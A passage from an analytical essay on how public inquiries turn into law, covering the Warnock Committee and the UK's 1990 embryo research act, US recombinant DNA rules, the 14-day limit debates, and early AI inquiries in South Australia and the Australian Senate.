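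Embryo research therefore survived because of the parliamentary timetable, while its supporters were losing the argument. The threat continued, and in December 1988 an MP used a motion to remind the House of the "substantial and sustained majorities" it had given to Powell's bill and to another on abortion (Hansard, 1988).

### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had already begun to set up their own regulator. Theodosiou and Johnson found an MRC memo of 6 November 1984 in the National Archives. According to the memo, Malcolm Macnaughton, the college's president, was worried by the strength of feeling in the Lords and might suggest a joint initiative, while Norman Fowler, the secretary of state, feared pressure for a moratorium and was thought to be planning to ask both bodies to regulate themselves.

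A week later Macnaughton, Anne McLaren and two others agreed to recommend a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Macnaughton and McLaren had both sat on the Warnock Committee, whose report had asked Parliament to create a licensing body of this kind. The press reported the plan in January 1985, and the authority came into being in March, a few weeks after the vote on Powell's bill.

Mary Donaldson, a former nurse who had been Lord Mayor of London, chaired the authority. It reviewed research projects, visited clinics and held researchers to the 14-day limit. It could refuse approval but had no legal power to close a laboratory, so it relied on publicity and on the influence of the two bodies behind it. In 1989 it became the Interim Licensing Authority, a name that reflected its temporary role until a law was passed.

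The voluntary scheme probably gave MPs evidence that outsiders could inspect this work and that researchers would tolerate inspection. It probably also gave the government an excuse to wait, since laboratories were under some control and no scandal was forcing the issue. But without the scheme, supporters of research could have offered only a promise of oversight when the next bill like Powell's came along.

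### The campaign for embryo research

Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, of the University of Cambridge, started a five-year programme in 1984 that included research on human embryos. A ban would have stopped much of it. That winter they wrote to MPs and newspapers and organised a meeting in the Commons for members of all parties. They worked with the Birth Control Campaign, which already had political contacts. The MRC at first preferred to keep a low profile, but after the February vote it assigned a staff member to help with the lobbying.

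In November 1985 the campaigners founded Progress. Disability charities, including MENCAP and MIND, supported it, and patients and women's groups joined the alliance. The campaigners increasingly focused on preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test an embryo for an inherited disease before placing it in the womb. By January 1988 a Progress briefing for MPs gave five lines to infertility treatment and 28 to preventing handicap.

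The change of emphasis made political sense. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32% to 51% when interviewers asked about research that would help to eliminate genetic diseases. PGD also divided opponents of embryo research. Powell approved of testing embryos and insisted that his bill would allow it, but an official warned him that doctors could not develop the test without further research, which the bill might prohibit. The chairman of a group of anti-abortion lawyers withdrew his support for the bill because it would let doctors discard embryos with genetic defects.

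The campaigners were promising PGD before it existed. McLaren, who drafted the Warnock report's two paragraphs on it, had doubted that testing embryos for abnormalities would be feasible for a considerable time. But in March 1985, a month after the vote, McLaren and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that the means were "just around the corner". Serious work on the human technique began only in 1986.

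Theodosiou and Johnson argue that Powell's challenge to scientists to name their projects helped bring about PGD. The timing fits, but Johnson was one of the Cambridge campaigners, and laboratory methods were also improving in those years. In April 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote, a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after PGD. Robert Winston, who led the team, thought the news had decisively altered opinion in Parliament. It cannot explain the Lords vote, because the Lords had already backed research in February, by almost three to one.

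### The alternative clauses and the free votes

The government consulted again in December 1986 and published a white paper, a formal statement of its plans, in November 1987. *Human Fertilisation and Embryology: A Framework for Legislation* accepted the Warnock Committee's proposal for a statutory licensing authority. On embryo research it offered two alternative clauses:

- one would make it a crime to do anything to a human embryo except prepare it for transfer to a woman's womb;
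- the other would allow research under licence for up to 14 days.

Members of both Houses would choose between the clauses in a free vote, in which parties do not tell their members how to vote. This let ministers sponsor the bill without taking sides on embryo research. IVF clinics would need a licence whichever side won, so MPs who disliked research had no reason to block the whole bill. Because the government controlled the timetable, neither side could win by delaying the bill until time ran out.

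The bill still waited two years for a place in the parliamentary programme. The House of Lords voted for the research clause on 8 February 1990, by 234 to 80, and the Commons followed on 23 April, by 364 to 193. Clarke, who had answered questions about the report in 1984, was health secretary by then.

The two Commons votes suggest that the 1985 result had exaggerated the opposition to research. Only 304 of the 650 MPs voted on Powell's bill, which came up on a Friday, when many members are in their constituencies. In 1990, 557 voted. The number against research fell by 45, while the number in favour rose by almost 300. The 1987 general election had replaced some MPs, and the campaign for research must have persuaded others. But many of the 1990 supporters were MPs who had stayed away in 1985, and Powell's opponents had gained time to reach them.

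### What the 1990 act allowed the HFEA to do

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) took over licensing in August 1991. According to *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff who carry out preimplantation genetic diagnosis, creating the HFEA was crucial to passing the act because the authority would make researchers publicly accountable.

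The act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The HFEA could grant licences for treatment, storage or research. To get a research licence, a laboratory had to show that it needed human embryos and that the project was necessary or desirable for a purpose the act listed. The original purposes were:

- treating infertility;
- understanding congenital disease;
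- understanding miscarriage;
- improving contraception;
- detecting genetic or chromosomal abnormalities in embryos before implantation.

The fifth was PGD. Ministers could add purposes by regulation, but only with Parliament's approval.

No licence could allow anyone to keep an embryo after the primitive streak appeared. The law kept Warnock's number by treating the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm were mixed, not counting any time in storage. Breaking this limit carried up to ten years in prison, while most work without a licence carried up to two. The HFEA's officials could enter licensed premises and take records, and its licence committees could revoke a licence.

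The act also restricted who could run the authority. Neither the chair nor the deputy could be a doctor or anyone who worked with embryos, and such people had to make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. Parliament thus wrote into law roughly the balance that ministers had chosen for the Warnock Committee.

### The Ethics Advisory Board

An ethics committee advised American officials on IVF five years before the Warnock report. Federal regulations of 1975 allowed the government to fund IVF research only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the application. No board was in place yet, so new grants stopped in August 1975. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* said that Louise Brown could not have been born in the United States because experiments there had virtually ceased for lack of money.

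The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare eventually appointed a board, which had one application to consider, from Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University. A lawyer, James Gaither, chaired the board, and its members included the ethicist Sissela Bok and the finance chairman of a chain of department stores, according to its report, *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). On 4 May 1979, the board reported that the embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person, and that research was acceptable up to 14 days. The National Academies later placed the board's position on the embryo midway between the two extremes.

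The government never formally rejected this advice. Officials disbanded the board in 1980, before it had approved any application, but left in place the regulation that required researchers to get its approval. The Guttmacher Institute describes the result as a de facto moratorium on federal funding. Soupart died in 1981 without receiving a grant.

The moratorium coincided with the presidencies of Ronald Reagan and George Bush, whose administrations opposed abortion, according to Hoke's *New Funds Possible For Embryo Research*. Congress stopped requiring the board's approval in 1993, but from 1996 it banned federal money for research that destroys embryos. Congress's own ethics board also stalled in the late 1980s. Its members disagreed so much about abortion that they could not finish appointing their advisers, according to Hostetler's *Split on Abortion Delays Bioethics Panel*.

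Opponents of embryo research had achieved in Washington, without a vote, much of what Powell could not get in London. But the moratorium covered only federal funding. Private clinics went on developing IVF, and the first American IVF baby was born in Virginia in December 1981. Opponents had helped to keep the research out of the federal funding system, the only one that could have set conditions on it.

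### The recombinant DNA bills of 1977 and 1978

In March 1977, a federal interagency committee agreed that the country needed a law to cover privately funded recombinant DNA research. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills over a few years. Most would have applied the NIH's safety standards to everyone, and hardly anyone proposed different standards.

The dispute was over who would enforce the rules. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new national commission, but many scientists feared it would be slow and political. Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities and states from setting stricter rules, as Cambridge had just done. Some campaigners thought communities had a right to set their own, while researchers worried that rules would differ from town to town.

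Scientists then turned against the legislation. As the bills moved forward, some of the people who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe, Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories*. In June 1977, 137 delegates to the Gordon Conference, where the alarm had begun four years earlier, signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Kennedy gave up the bill that autumn. A milder bill died in 1978 without a vote of the full House of Representatives.

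Genentech, a company founded in 1976 to use the new technique, therefore had no federal duty to follow the Guidelines. As far as anyone knows, the lack of a legal duty did no harm, mainly because the laboratory strain of *E. coli* proved as weak as its defenders said. If the strain had proved dangerous, the NIH could have cut off grants but could not have stopped a company.

British embryologists lobbied for regulation in the late 1980s because another bill like Powell's might pass if Parliament did not regulate their work. American molecular biologists, who would keep their grants and the rules they had helped to write if Congress did nothing, lobbied against regulation in 1977. An inquiry's chair can work out early on who will be content if nothing happens, and those people are likely to resist the report.

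### How often governments act on inquiries

Most of the general evidence comes from British inquiries into disasters and scandals. In December 2017 the Institute for Government reported that the government had spent £639 million on inquiries over 30 years. The institute's *Government must act on public inquiry recommendations* reports that select committees had fully followed up only six of the 68 inquiries since 1990. The institute's best example of follow-up was the inquiry into deaths at hospitals in Mid Staffordshire. *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, also from the institute, describes how the Department of Health published an interim plan within a month and a detailed one nine months later, and how the health committee held its own investigation.

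The figure of six out of 68 measures Parliament's attention, and a government might carry out a report that no committee ever examined. A later count measures adoption more directly. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which examined the murders of babies at a hospital in Chester, looked at 29 earlier inquiries and found that 302 of their more than 1,400 recommendations, about a fifth, had been adopted, according to McKee, Pannell and Norris (2025) of the Institute for Government. This count gives a change to a form the same weight as a new regulator, and some recommendations deserve to fail, but the record is still not good.

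Long inquiries also continue after the politicians who ordered them have left office. During the seven years of the Grenfell Tower inquiry, Britain had five prime ministers, and seven secretaries of state ran the department responsible.

The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee, which Norton chaired, reported in September 2024. It said the frequent failure to carry out recommendations that governments had accepted was "inexcusable", according to Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries under scrutiny*. It mainly proposed a permanent parliamentary committee that would publish every report and government response in one place, check progress and question ministers. 5 Essex Chambers' *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations* explains that members also considered independent monitors like those in Australia, who sometimes carry out physical inspections, but preferred a parliamentary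 committee.

The UK Government replied in February 2025 with its *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). Ministers accepted most of the advice on running inquiries and promised to publish guidance. They said the monitoring committee was a matter for Parliament, and they would not commit to changing the law. Many of the changes that needed legislation dated from a 2014 Lords report. Norton told MPs in June 2026 that governments had promised to legislate when parliamentary time allowed, "and it never allowed", according to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Inquiry into the Recommendations of the Infected Blood Inquiry (Stage 1)* (2026).

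The government now keeps an online record of recommendations made since 2024, with its response to each and updates on progress. The record began with the inquiries into infected blood and Grenfell Tower. In October 2026 the government added the Angiolini Inquiry, which followed the murder of Sarah Everard by a police officer (Cabinet Office, *Angiolini Inquiry recommendations*, 2026). In a written answer in March 2026, a minister said the promised handbook for people who run inquiries was still due "in due course". Simon Hoare, who chairs the Commons committee, expected the committee to take on the job of monitoring. It was still taking evidence on how to do this on 3 November, according to its list of past events.

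The legal scholar Emma Ireton doubts that the framework is the main problem, and argues that better decisions by ministers and chairs in individual inquiries would do more good than a new structure. The older cases give this view some support. Britain had no tracker or monitoring committee in 1984, but the Warnock report still became law. In the United States, the Ethics Advisory Board had a formal role under federal regulations and was still disbanded.

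### What carries a report into law

An interim regulator is the easiest useful step to take early because it needs no legislation. Before it reports, a panel could ask professional bodies or funders to start one. The organisers should say publicly that the arrangement is temporary and set a review date, because otherwise ministers may come to see it as a permanent solution.

A draft bill saves time and exposes problems that general recommendations hide. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, often attaches one to its reports. The Warnock Committee did not attach one, and MPs waited three years for an outline of the alternative clauses. If the Canadian commission on reproductive technologies had tried to draft a bill for its national licensing system, its lawyers would have had to say which government had the power to create that system. But members who agree on a principle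 may disagree about the wording of a bill.

Reports also need a sponsor in government who will find parliamentary time. The sponsor need not agree with every recommendation, as the free votes of 1990 showed, but must want the matter settled. Civil servants can provide continuity when ministers change. Roy Cunningham, who advised Powell on his bill in 1985, later led the team of policy officials who worked on the 1990 bill.

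Organised supporters can keep a report from being forgotten if their interests depend on a law. Scientists organised first, in 1984, but patients and charities allowed the campaign to claim that it spoke for people outside the laboratory. Supporters also distort a report by promoting the parts that help them. The campaign group Progress talked mainly about genetic disease, and the committee's wider proposals on infertility treatment received less attention.

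A duty to respond would at least stop a government from quietly ignoring a report. The *Inquiries Act 2005* sets ministers no deadline for replying. An inquiry's terms of reference could include a date by which the government would answer each recommendation and give reasons for any refusal, although only an act could bind a later government. The infected blood inquiry's terms of reference covered the adequacy of the government's response, so its chair, Brian Langstaff, kept the inquiry open after its final report to watch what ministers did. The chair of an early inquiry could ask for similar wording before accepting the job.

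## Judging the lasting effects

A chair who keeps an inquiry open for a year after its report can find out whether ministers acted on it. Finding out whether the rules did any good takes decades, and the evidence is hard to interpret because the rules were meant to prevent harm that had not yet happened. If no disaster follows, that does not show whether the rules prevented one or the danger was small all along.

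### What a quiet record proves

When disasters are rare, going decades without one is weak evidence that the rules worked. Suppose that without rules a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster over thirty years, and that good rules would cut the chance to 1%. Thirty years without a disaster would then be 99% likely if the rules worked and 90% likely if they were useless. An observer who began 50% confident in the rules should end only about 52% confident.

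If the chance of harm without rules was instead 90%, and good rules cut it to 9%, the same quiet years should raise the observer's confidence in the rules to about 90%. A clean record is good evidence for the rules only if there is a separate reason to think the danger was large. That reason has to come from experiments on the danger, the experience of people who worked without the rules, or accidents with similar materials.

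### Recombinant DNA with and without the rules

The tests on mice and gut bacteria in the late 1970s measured the danger directly and found it low for K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. American companies had no legal duty to follow the NIH Guidelines, and the San Francisco insulin team worked outside them in 1977 when it used an uncertified plasmid, which caused no harm.

The relaxation of the rules is better evidence. If strict containment had been preventing a disaster, something should have gone wrong once researchers could do most K-12 work under the lightest precautions. Laboratories have worked that way since about 1980, and nobody has traced an outbreak to it. The strict rules of 1976 therefore probably prevented very little harm in the experiments they mainly governed.

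That reasoning does not cover the experiments that the NIH prohibited, such as cloning genes for the most potent toxins. Accidents with natural germs suggest that these prohibitions were worth having, because containment sometimes fails and the harm then depends heavily on what escapes. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

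The drawbacks of the rules are easier to see than the benefits. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which the rules allowed only in a P4 (maximum-containment) laboratory. The group travelled to Porton Down, a British military research site, to do the work, but later found that rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, partly because synthetic DNA was exempt from the restrictions on human DNA, and announced in September that their bacteria had made human insulin. The rules did not stop the product, but they hindered Gilbert's group more than Genentech.

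A precaution is not wasted just because the harm never happens, though it may still have been too burdensome. When the NIH issued its rules for recombinant DNA research in 1976, nobody knew how dangerous the work was, and the agency began relaxing the rules within three years. That approach seems reasonable, even though the danger turned out to be small.

### The end of the RAC

The RAC lasted until 2019, but after K-12 work had become routine, it concentrated on gene therapy, in which doctors put working genes into a patient's cells. It reviewed proposals in public, and in 1990 it approved a trial in which NIH doctors treated a four-year-old girl for an inherited immune deficiency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, also had to approve each trial. In 1997 the NIH ended the RAC's power to approve trials and limited it to giving advice.

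In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then asked other researchers who used the same type of virus to check their records. They reported 691 serious adverse events, only 39 of which they had reported promptly, as the NIH Guidelines required. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatment may not have caused the events. Still, relying on scientists to report their own problems had worked much better in the 1970s, when other scientists could repeat an experiment on the K-12 strain of E. coli and no company's share price depended on the result.

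In April 2019 the NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials because the FDA was already doing so. It replaced the RAC with the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which advises on emerging biotechnology in general but has no approval role. The rest of the 1976 system stayed in place. The Guidelines remained a condition of NIH funding, and local committees continued to review experiments. The four physical containment levels had long since become the biosafety levels that laboratories use for many kinds of germs.

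A committee that closes because another regulator has taken over its work has mostly succeeded. But closing the RAC still reduced public debate, as did the New Zealand government's abolition of its bioethics council. The RAC had argued in public about what doctors should be allowed to try, while the FDA treats most applications as commercially confidential.

### The 14-day rule from 1990 to 2015

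Other countries took up the 14-day limit. Spain wrote it into law in 1988, two years before Britain did. Sweden, Australia, the Netherlands and Canada followed, and China and India put it in national guidelines. The US National Academies recommended it to American stem cell scientists in 2005, and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) adopted it for its members the next year. Germany passed a law in 1990 that banned research on embryos altogether.

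Between 2001 and 2015 the British Parliament made three large changes to the law around the 14-day limit on embryo research but kept the limit itself. The first followed the discovery of human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. In the winter of 2000–01 both Houses used the system as its designers had intended and approved regulations that also allowed the HFEA to license research into serious disease in general. The Commons vote was 366 to 174.

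In 2008 Parliament amended the act to let researchers make hybrid embryos, for example by putting human DNA into a cow's egg, because human eggs were scarce. MPs rejected a ban on them by 336 votes to 176. The research then made no progress, and in *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson listed hybrid embryos among the scientific "dead ends" that had not justified the time Parliament spent on them.

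The 2015 regulations had a better outcome. They let clinics move the parents' main DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, and faults in it pass from mother to child. A team in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment. Parliament has also replaced the Warnock Committee's ten-year limit on storing embryos with one of 55 years.

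### Reaching the limit

The two teams that came close to the limit in 2016, in Cambridge and New York, destroyed their embryos to stay within it, The Verge Today reported. No American federal law required the New York team to stop. In a piece published with the studies, the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues wrote that the rule had been effective "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it".

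The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body funded by the Nuffield Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the MRC, held a workshop on whether the original reasons for the 14-day limit on human embryo research still applied, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) was the first to act. On 26 May 2021 it dropped the limit from its guidelines without naming a new one, and recommended that reviewers judge longer studies case by case, as the Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021) reports. The society cannot override national law, so British researchers still had to stop at 14 days.

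The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) record that a clear majority of its members, though not all, favoured keeping a fixed limit on growing embryos in the lab and asking the government to set it at 28 days. Nine of the 14 members present were lay people. An advisory body in the Netherlands had recommended the same limit a year earlier, and Sweden and Norway were considering it. The members thought a definite upper limit was important for public confidence. They also noted that researchers can study later stages with tissue from miscarriages and abortions, which reduces the need to grow embryos beyond 28 days.

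On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published the results of a much longer review, which included a public dialogue. It found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions. The extra time would let researchers study more of the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers would have to justify a time limit for each project that went beyond 14 days, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence.

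The HFEA and the council would both keep a fixed limit that everyone can understand and add graded, project-by-project control like the NIH's for recombinant DNA. Parliament would have to pass the change. A minister told the Lords on 1 July 2026 that the government was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation, according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment* (2026).

### Was it ever a moral limit?

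In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, points out that scientists accepted the limit while it did not hinder their work and began asking for an extension once they could make use of one. She suggests that the rule may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". She also objects that the public hears about future benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most, and that earlier promises about stem cells now look exaggerated.

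Her second point has some support. A research programme, the Human Developmental Biology Initiative (HDBI), started the 2023 public dialogue that campaigners often cite. In its report on the dialogue, HDBI credits embryo research with several "unforeseen benefits". Wellcome, which has long funded developmental biology, paid for the Nuffield review. Norah Fogarty, who studies embryos at King's College London, replies that the council's working group sought out people from under-represented groups, and that its citizens' summit of 110 people was a normal size.

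The first point is right about the years before 2016, but less so about the ten years since. Researchers who could probably have gone further destroyed their embryos and asked for a change in the law, as the Warnock Committee wanted. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity that grew out of the 1985 campaign for embryo research, says the limit discourages even projects that only approach 14 days, because they struggle to get permission and funding.

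Opponents of embryo research can fairly say they predicted this. If Parliament moves the limit to 30 days, they will ask what would stop another extension once laboratories can keep embryos alive for 40. The HFEA's remark about tissue from miscarriages is a better answer than any the Warnock Committee had, because it does not depend on what laboratories can do. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, calls the rule a notable success because it is clear and stable and has built trust, and urges caution about changing it for the same reasons.

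### Did clear rules help British science?

In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind, argues that the clarity the Warnock Committee provided encouraged investment and economic growth. BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, an interview about the book, presents British IVF regulation as a "gold standard" that took the politics out of the technology.

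The claim reached Parliament on 29 January 2026, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath said the committee's framework had become "a national competitive advantage", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. He credited the point to the Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe (a different Harding). In her own remarks that month, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) and *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), she praised the committee's moral work but did not mention the economy. She also said the committee had settled public opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the six years of argument that followed its report.

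Clear rules might help because a laboratory or an investor can plan for ten years if Parliament is unlikely to ban the work after three. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, when American policy was turning against the research. Britain was also the first country to license mitochondrial donation.

Comparison with other countries weakens the claim. Germany's ban was at least as clear as Britain's rule, and it drove the work abroad, so permission must have helped Britain as much as clarity did. James Thomson first obtained human embryonic stem cells in 1998 at the University of Wisconsin, using private money because the federal government would not fund the work. Some 400,000 IVF babies have been born in Britain, but IVF accounts for roughly 3% of births there, close to the 2% to 3% in the United States, which has no national licensing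 system. The share is much higher in Denmark and Spain.

The best measurement comes from the United States, where President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in 2012 that American research in the field then fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. It began to recover in 2004, mostly at leading universities and through work with foreign partners. This is good evidence that government policy affects how much research a country does, but it does not show that an inquiry or a clear limit helps, because the policy changed funding.

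Nobody appears to have compared British investment or publications before and after 1990 with those of similar countries. Such a study would be difficult because Britain already led the field when the committee began work. The claim that the 1990 act helped is strongest when the alternative is Powell's proposed ban, and compared with that the act plainly did help. British scientists faced a real prospect of the ban, which the Commons voted for by more than three to one in 1985.

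People who work in the field now also blame the act for holding them back. Danielle Hamm, the Nuffield Council's director, has warned that Britain risks "falling behind", according to PET's *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations*. According to an article on PoliticsHome, Parliament has updated the act only once, and it could become a barrier to innovation. An early rule may help an industry for a generation and then hinder it, so any judgement of its effects depends partly on when it is made.

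### The inquiries that nobody cites

Verity Harding's book draws on the space race, IVF and the internet. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding sums up one lesson as "History gives us hope". All three cases are famous, and the outer space treaty and the IVF rules are famous because they turned out well. Anyone who studies only admired inquiries will conclude that inquiries work, even if most of them fail.

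Some inquiries are less admired. The Canadian government dismissed four of the nine members of its commission on reproductive technologies, and the national licensing system that the others proposed failed in the Supreme Court. Five years before the Warnock Committee, the American Ethics Advisory Board reached much the same view of embryos, but the government let the board lapse.

An inquiry can do more harm when its findings are used selectively than when they are ignored. In 1988 British ministers asked a small working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood to advise on BSE, a new brain disease in cattle that had spread through feed made from dead animals. Nobody was known to have caught it. The working party reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong.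 Ministers repeated the reassurance for years and paid less attention to the warning. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from BSE, and 178 people in Britain have died of it.

The working party did useful things too, such as recommending that farmers destroy sick cattle. But it shows how an early inquiry can do harm by giving a government expert support for no longer worrying. Asilomar would look much like the working party today if K-12 had turned out to be dangerous.

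To correct for the focus on famous cases, a researcher would have to pick a few countries, list every inquiry they set up over several decades into a new technology before it did harm, and only then look up what happened. Nobody seems to have done this. Until somebody does, the famous cases can show how an inquiry may succeed, but not how often inquiries do.

### The two cases by the three tests

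The recombinant DNA scientists got good information when an experiment could answer the question, such as how K-12 behaves in the gut. They were worse at finding out what others had a reason to hide. They did not learn of the Soviet weapons programme, and the same weakness was still evident a generation later in the 652 late reports on gene therapy. The Warnock Committee got the information it needed because its hardest question was moral and because clinics wanted a law. It was less successful at predicting. McLaren's doubts about embryo testing, for example, proved too cautious within six years.

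Both sets of rules passed the test of legitimacy, the IVF rules more convincingly. No scientist anywhere is known to have broken the 14-day limit, and the people who lost the vote in 1990 have continued to campaign openly. In November 2001 the Pro-Life Alliance, a small political party, persuaded a High Court judge that the 1990 act did not cover embryos made by cloning, because the act defined an embryo in terms of fertilisation. Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later overturned the judge's ruling. Opponents of the American DNA rules had fewer ways to appeal, since scientists and officials had settled most of the matter among themselves. Many of those opponents went on to oppose engineered crops.

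The DNA rules have the stronger claim to durability, because the NIH could change them without a vote in Congress and did so repeatedly as evidence came in. Britain's limit has lasted 36 years, but it has been tested only in the last ten, and Parliament must pass a new act to change it. France's 2021 bioethics law, which contains its own 14-day limit, avoids some of this difficulty by requiring legislators to review the whole subject again within seven years. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what the next update might mean for embryos and embryo models.

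Embryo models are the hardest test for the British act. Scientists can now grow these structures from stem cells, without egg or sperm, and they closely resemble early embryos. The Warnock Committee's limit runs from the day of fertilisation, but these models are never fertilised. Thompson says the act does not explicitly regulate them, and in 2024 researchers adopted a voluntary code of practice instead. The Nuffield Council has recommended moving from a voluntary code to law in the medium term.

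## Inquiries into AI so far

Legislators have run most of the inquiries into AI so far. Their committees usually report within months, and ministers do not have to follow their advice. Australia's first royal commission on the subject started work only in October 2026, and Britain has not appointed an independent body on AI comparable to the Warnock Committee. All of these inquiries began after companies had started selling AI products, so their members heard about harm that had already happened as well as predictions about more capable systems.

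### South Australia's royal commission

Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, announced the commission on 10 August 2026, shortly after returning from the United States. He had met OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple there and signed a memorandum of understanding with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026).

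South Australia wanted its royal commission on AI to produce policy proposals rather than a judicial examination of the past, according to the state government's *Royal Commission to examine artificial intelligence*. The state had taken the same approach in royal commissions on early childhood education and domestic violence. This makes the commission the clearest example yet of a forward-looking inquiry into AI.

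Three commissioners began work on 1 October. The chair, Iain Ross, is an economist and former Federal Court judge who led the national workplace tribunal for more than a decade and once worked for the Australian Council of Trade Unions. Kate Pounder was the first chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the technology industry. Christopher Manning is a professor of machine learning at Stanford University and directed its AI laboratory from 2018 to 2025. Malinauskas had wanted people who understood work and labour as well as people who knew the technology.

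The commission's first publication was its terms of reference. The Queenslander's *Former judge selected as nation-first AI probe boots up* (2026) reports that the commissioners must study how AI could raise productivity and growth, how to limit its effects on employment, and how schools should use it. They must also consider AI's effects on trust and the democratic process, and recommend practical steps for the short to medium term. One heading covers rules for the safe and responsible development of AI, but a state can do little about how companies in California build their models. Most of the terms concern services that the state runs itself, such as schools.

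The commission's scope excludes data centres, according to Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* (2026), although the August announcement had listed AI infrastructure, including its use of electricity and water, among the topics. In May an infrastructure company, Firmus Technologies, had bought land at Tailem Bend and Port Augusta to build AI computing centres. Residents were already organising on the issue, and a petition against data centres in the state circulated in June. Malinauskas called data centres "simply an infrastructure play" and thought the main question was how society used the technology.

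The exclusion saves time for Ross and his colleagues, who have only nine months, as leaving out abortion did for the Warnock Committee. Other inquiries, including one in the federal Senate, are examining data centres. But the commission plans community forums, and the commissioners cannot take up the question that most worries people who attend from Tailem Bend.

The state's connections with OpenAI are a bigger risk to the commission's legitimacy. Under their memorandum, the state and OpenAI will explore ways to develop skills, speed up research and attract investment. The South Australian Government (2026) said in its announcement that Pounder had worked with OpenAI, but did not describe the work. Manning is a partner in AIX Ventures, an investment firm that backs AI start-ups, and also works for an AI company. None of this shows that the commissioners will favour the industry, and few people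 understand AI well without having worked in it. But two of the three commissioners have had professional ties to AI companies, whereas specialists were a minority on the Warnock Committee. A public register of the commissioners' interests would let outsiders judge for themselves.

The government expects the inquiry to cost up to 3 million Australian dollars, about as much as its last royal commission. Ashton Hurn, the state's opposition leader, called it "a $3 million headline on the taxpayer dime" that might repeat Parliament's work. A state parliamentary committee had made 15 recommendations on AI and asked for consistent national laws, and Hurn asked how many of the 15 the government had carried out. The Parliament of South Australia's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows some overlap, since the committee's subjects included privacy, bias and the state's chances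 of attracting AI investment. But submissions closed in August 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Hurn's question still deserved an answer, because a government that has not dealt with one report may treat the next the same way.

The state's unions supported the commission, and the government promised not to hold back any state rules on AI until the commission had made its findings. Governments commonly use a pending inquiry as an excuse for delay, and the promise removes that excuse. The final report is due by 1 July 2027.

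### The Senate committee of 2024

Australia's federal Parliament had already completed one inquiry. The Senate created its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator, as chair and David Shoebridge, of the Greens, as deputy chair. The Parliament of Australia's *Terms of reference* include recent trends in generative AI, "bias, discrimination and error", and other countries' responses to the risks.

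The committee reported that November. Its members wanted laws on high-risk uses of AI that would apply across the whole economy, and they warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm because nobody fully understood its capabilities (Muscat, 2024, *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*). The opposition Coalition was less keen on regulation. In *Dissenting report*, its senators McGrath and Reynolds agreed that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges, but argued that any framework should avoid getting in the way of the opportunities AI offers.

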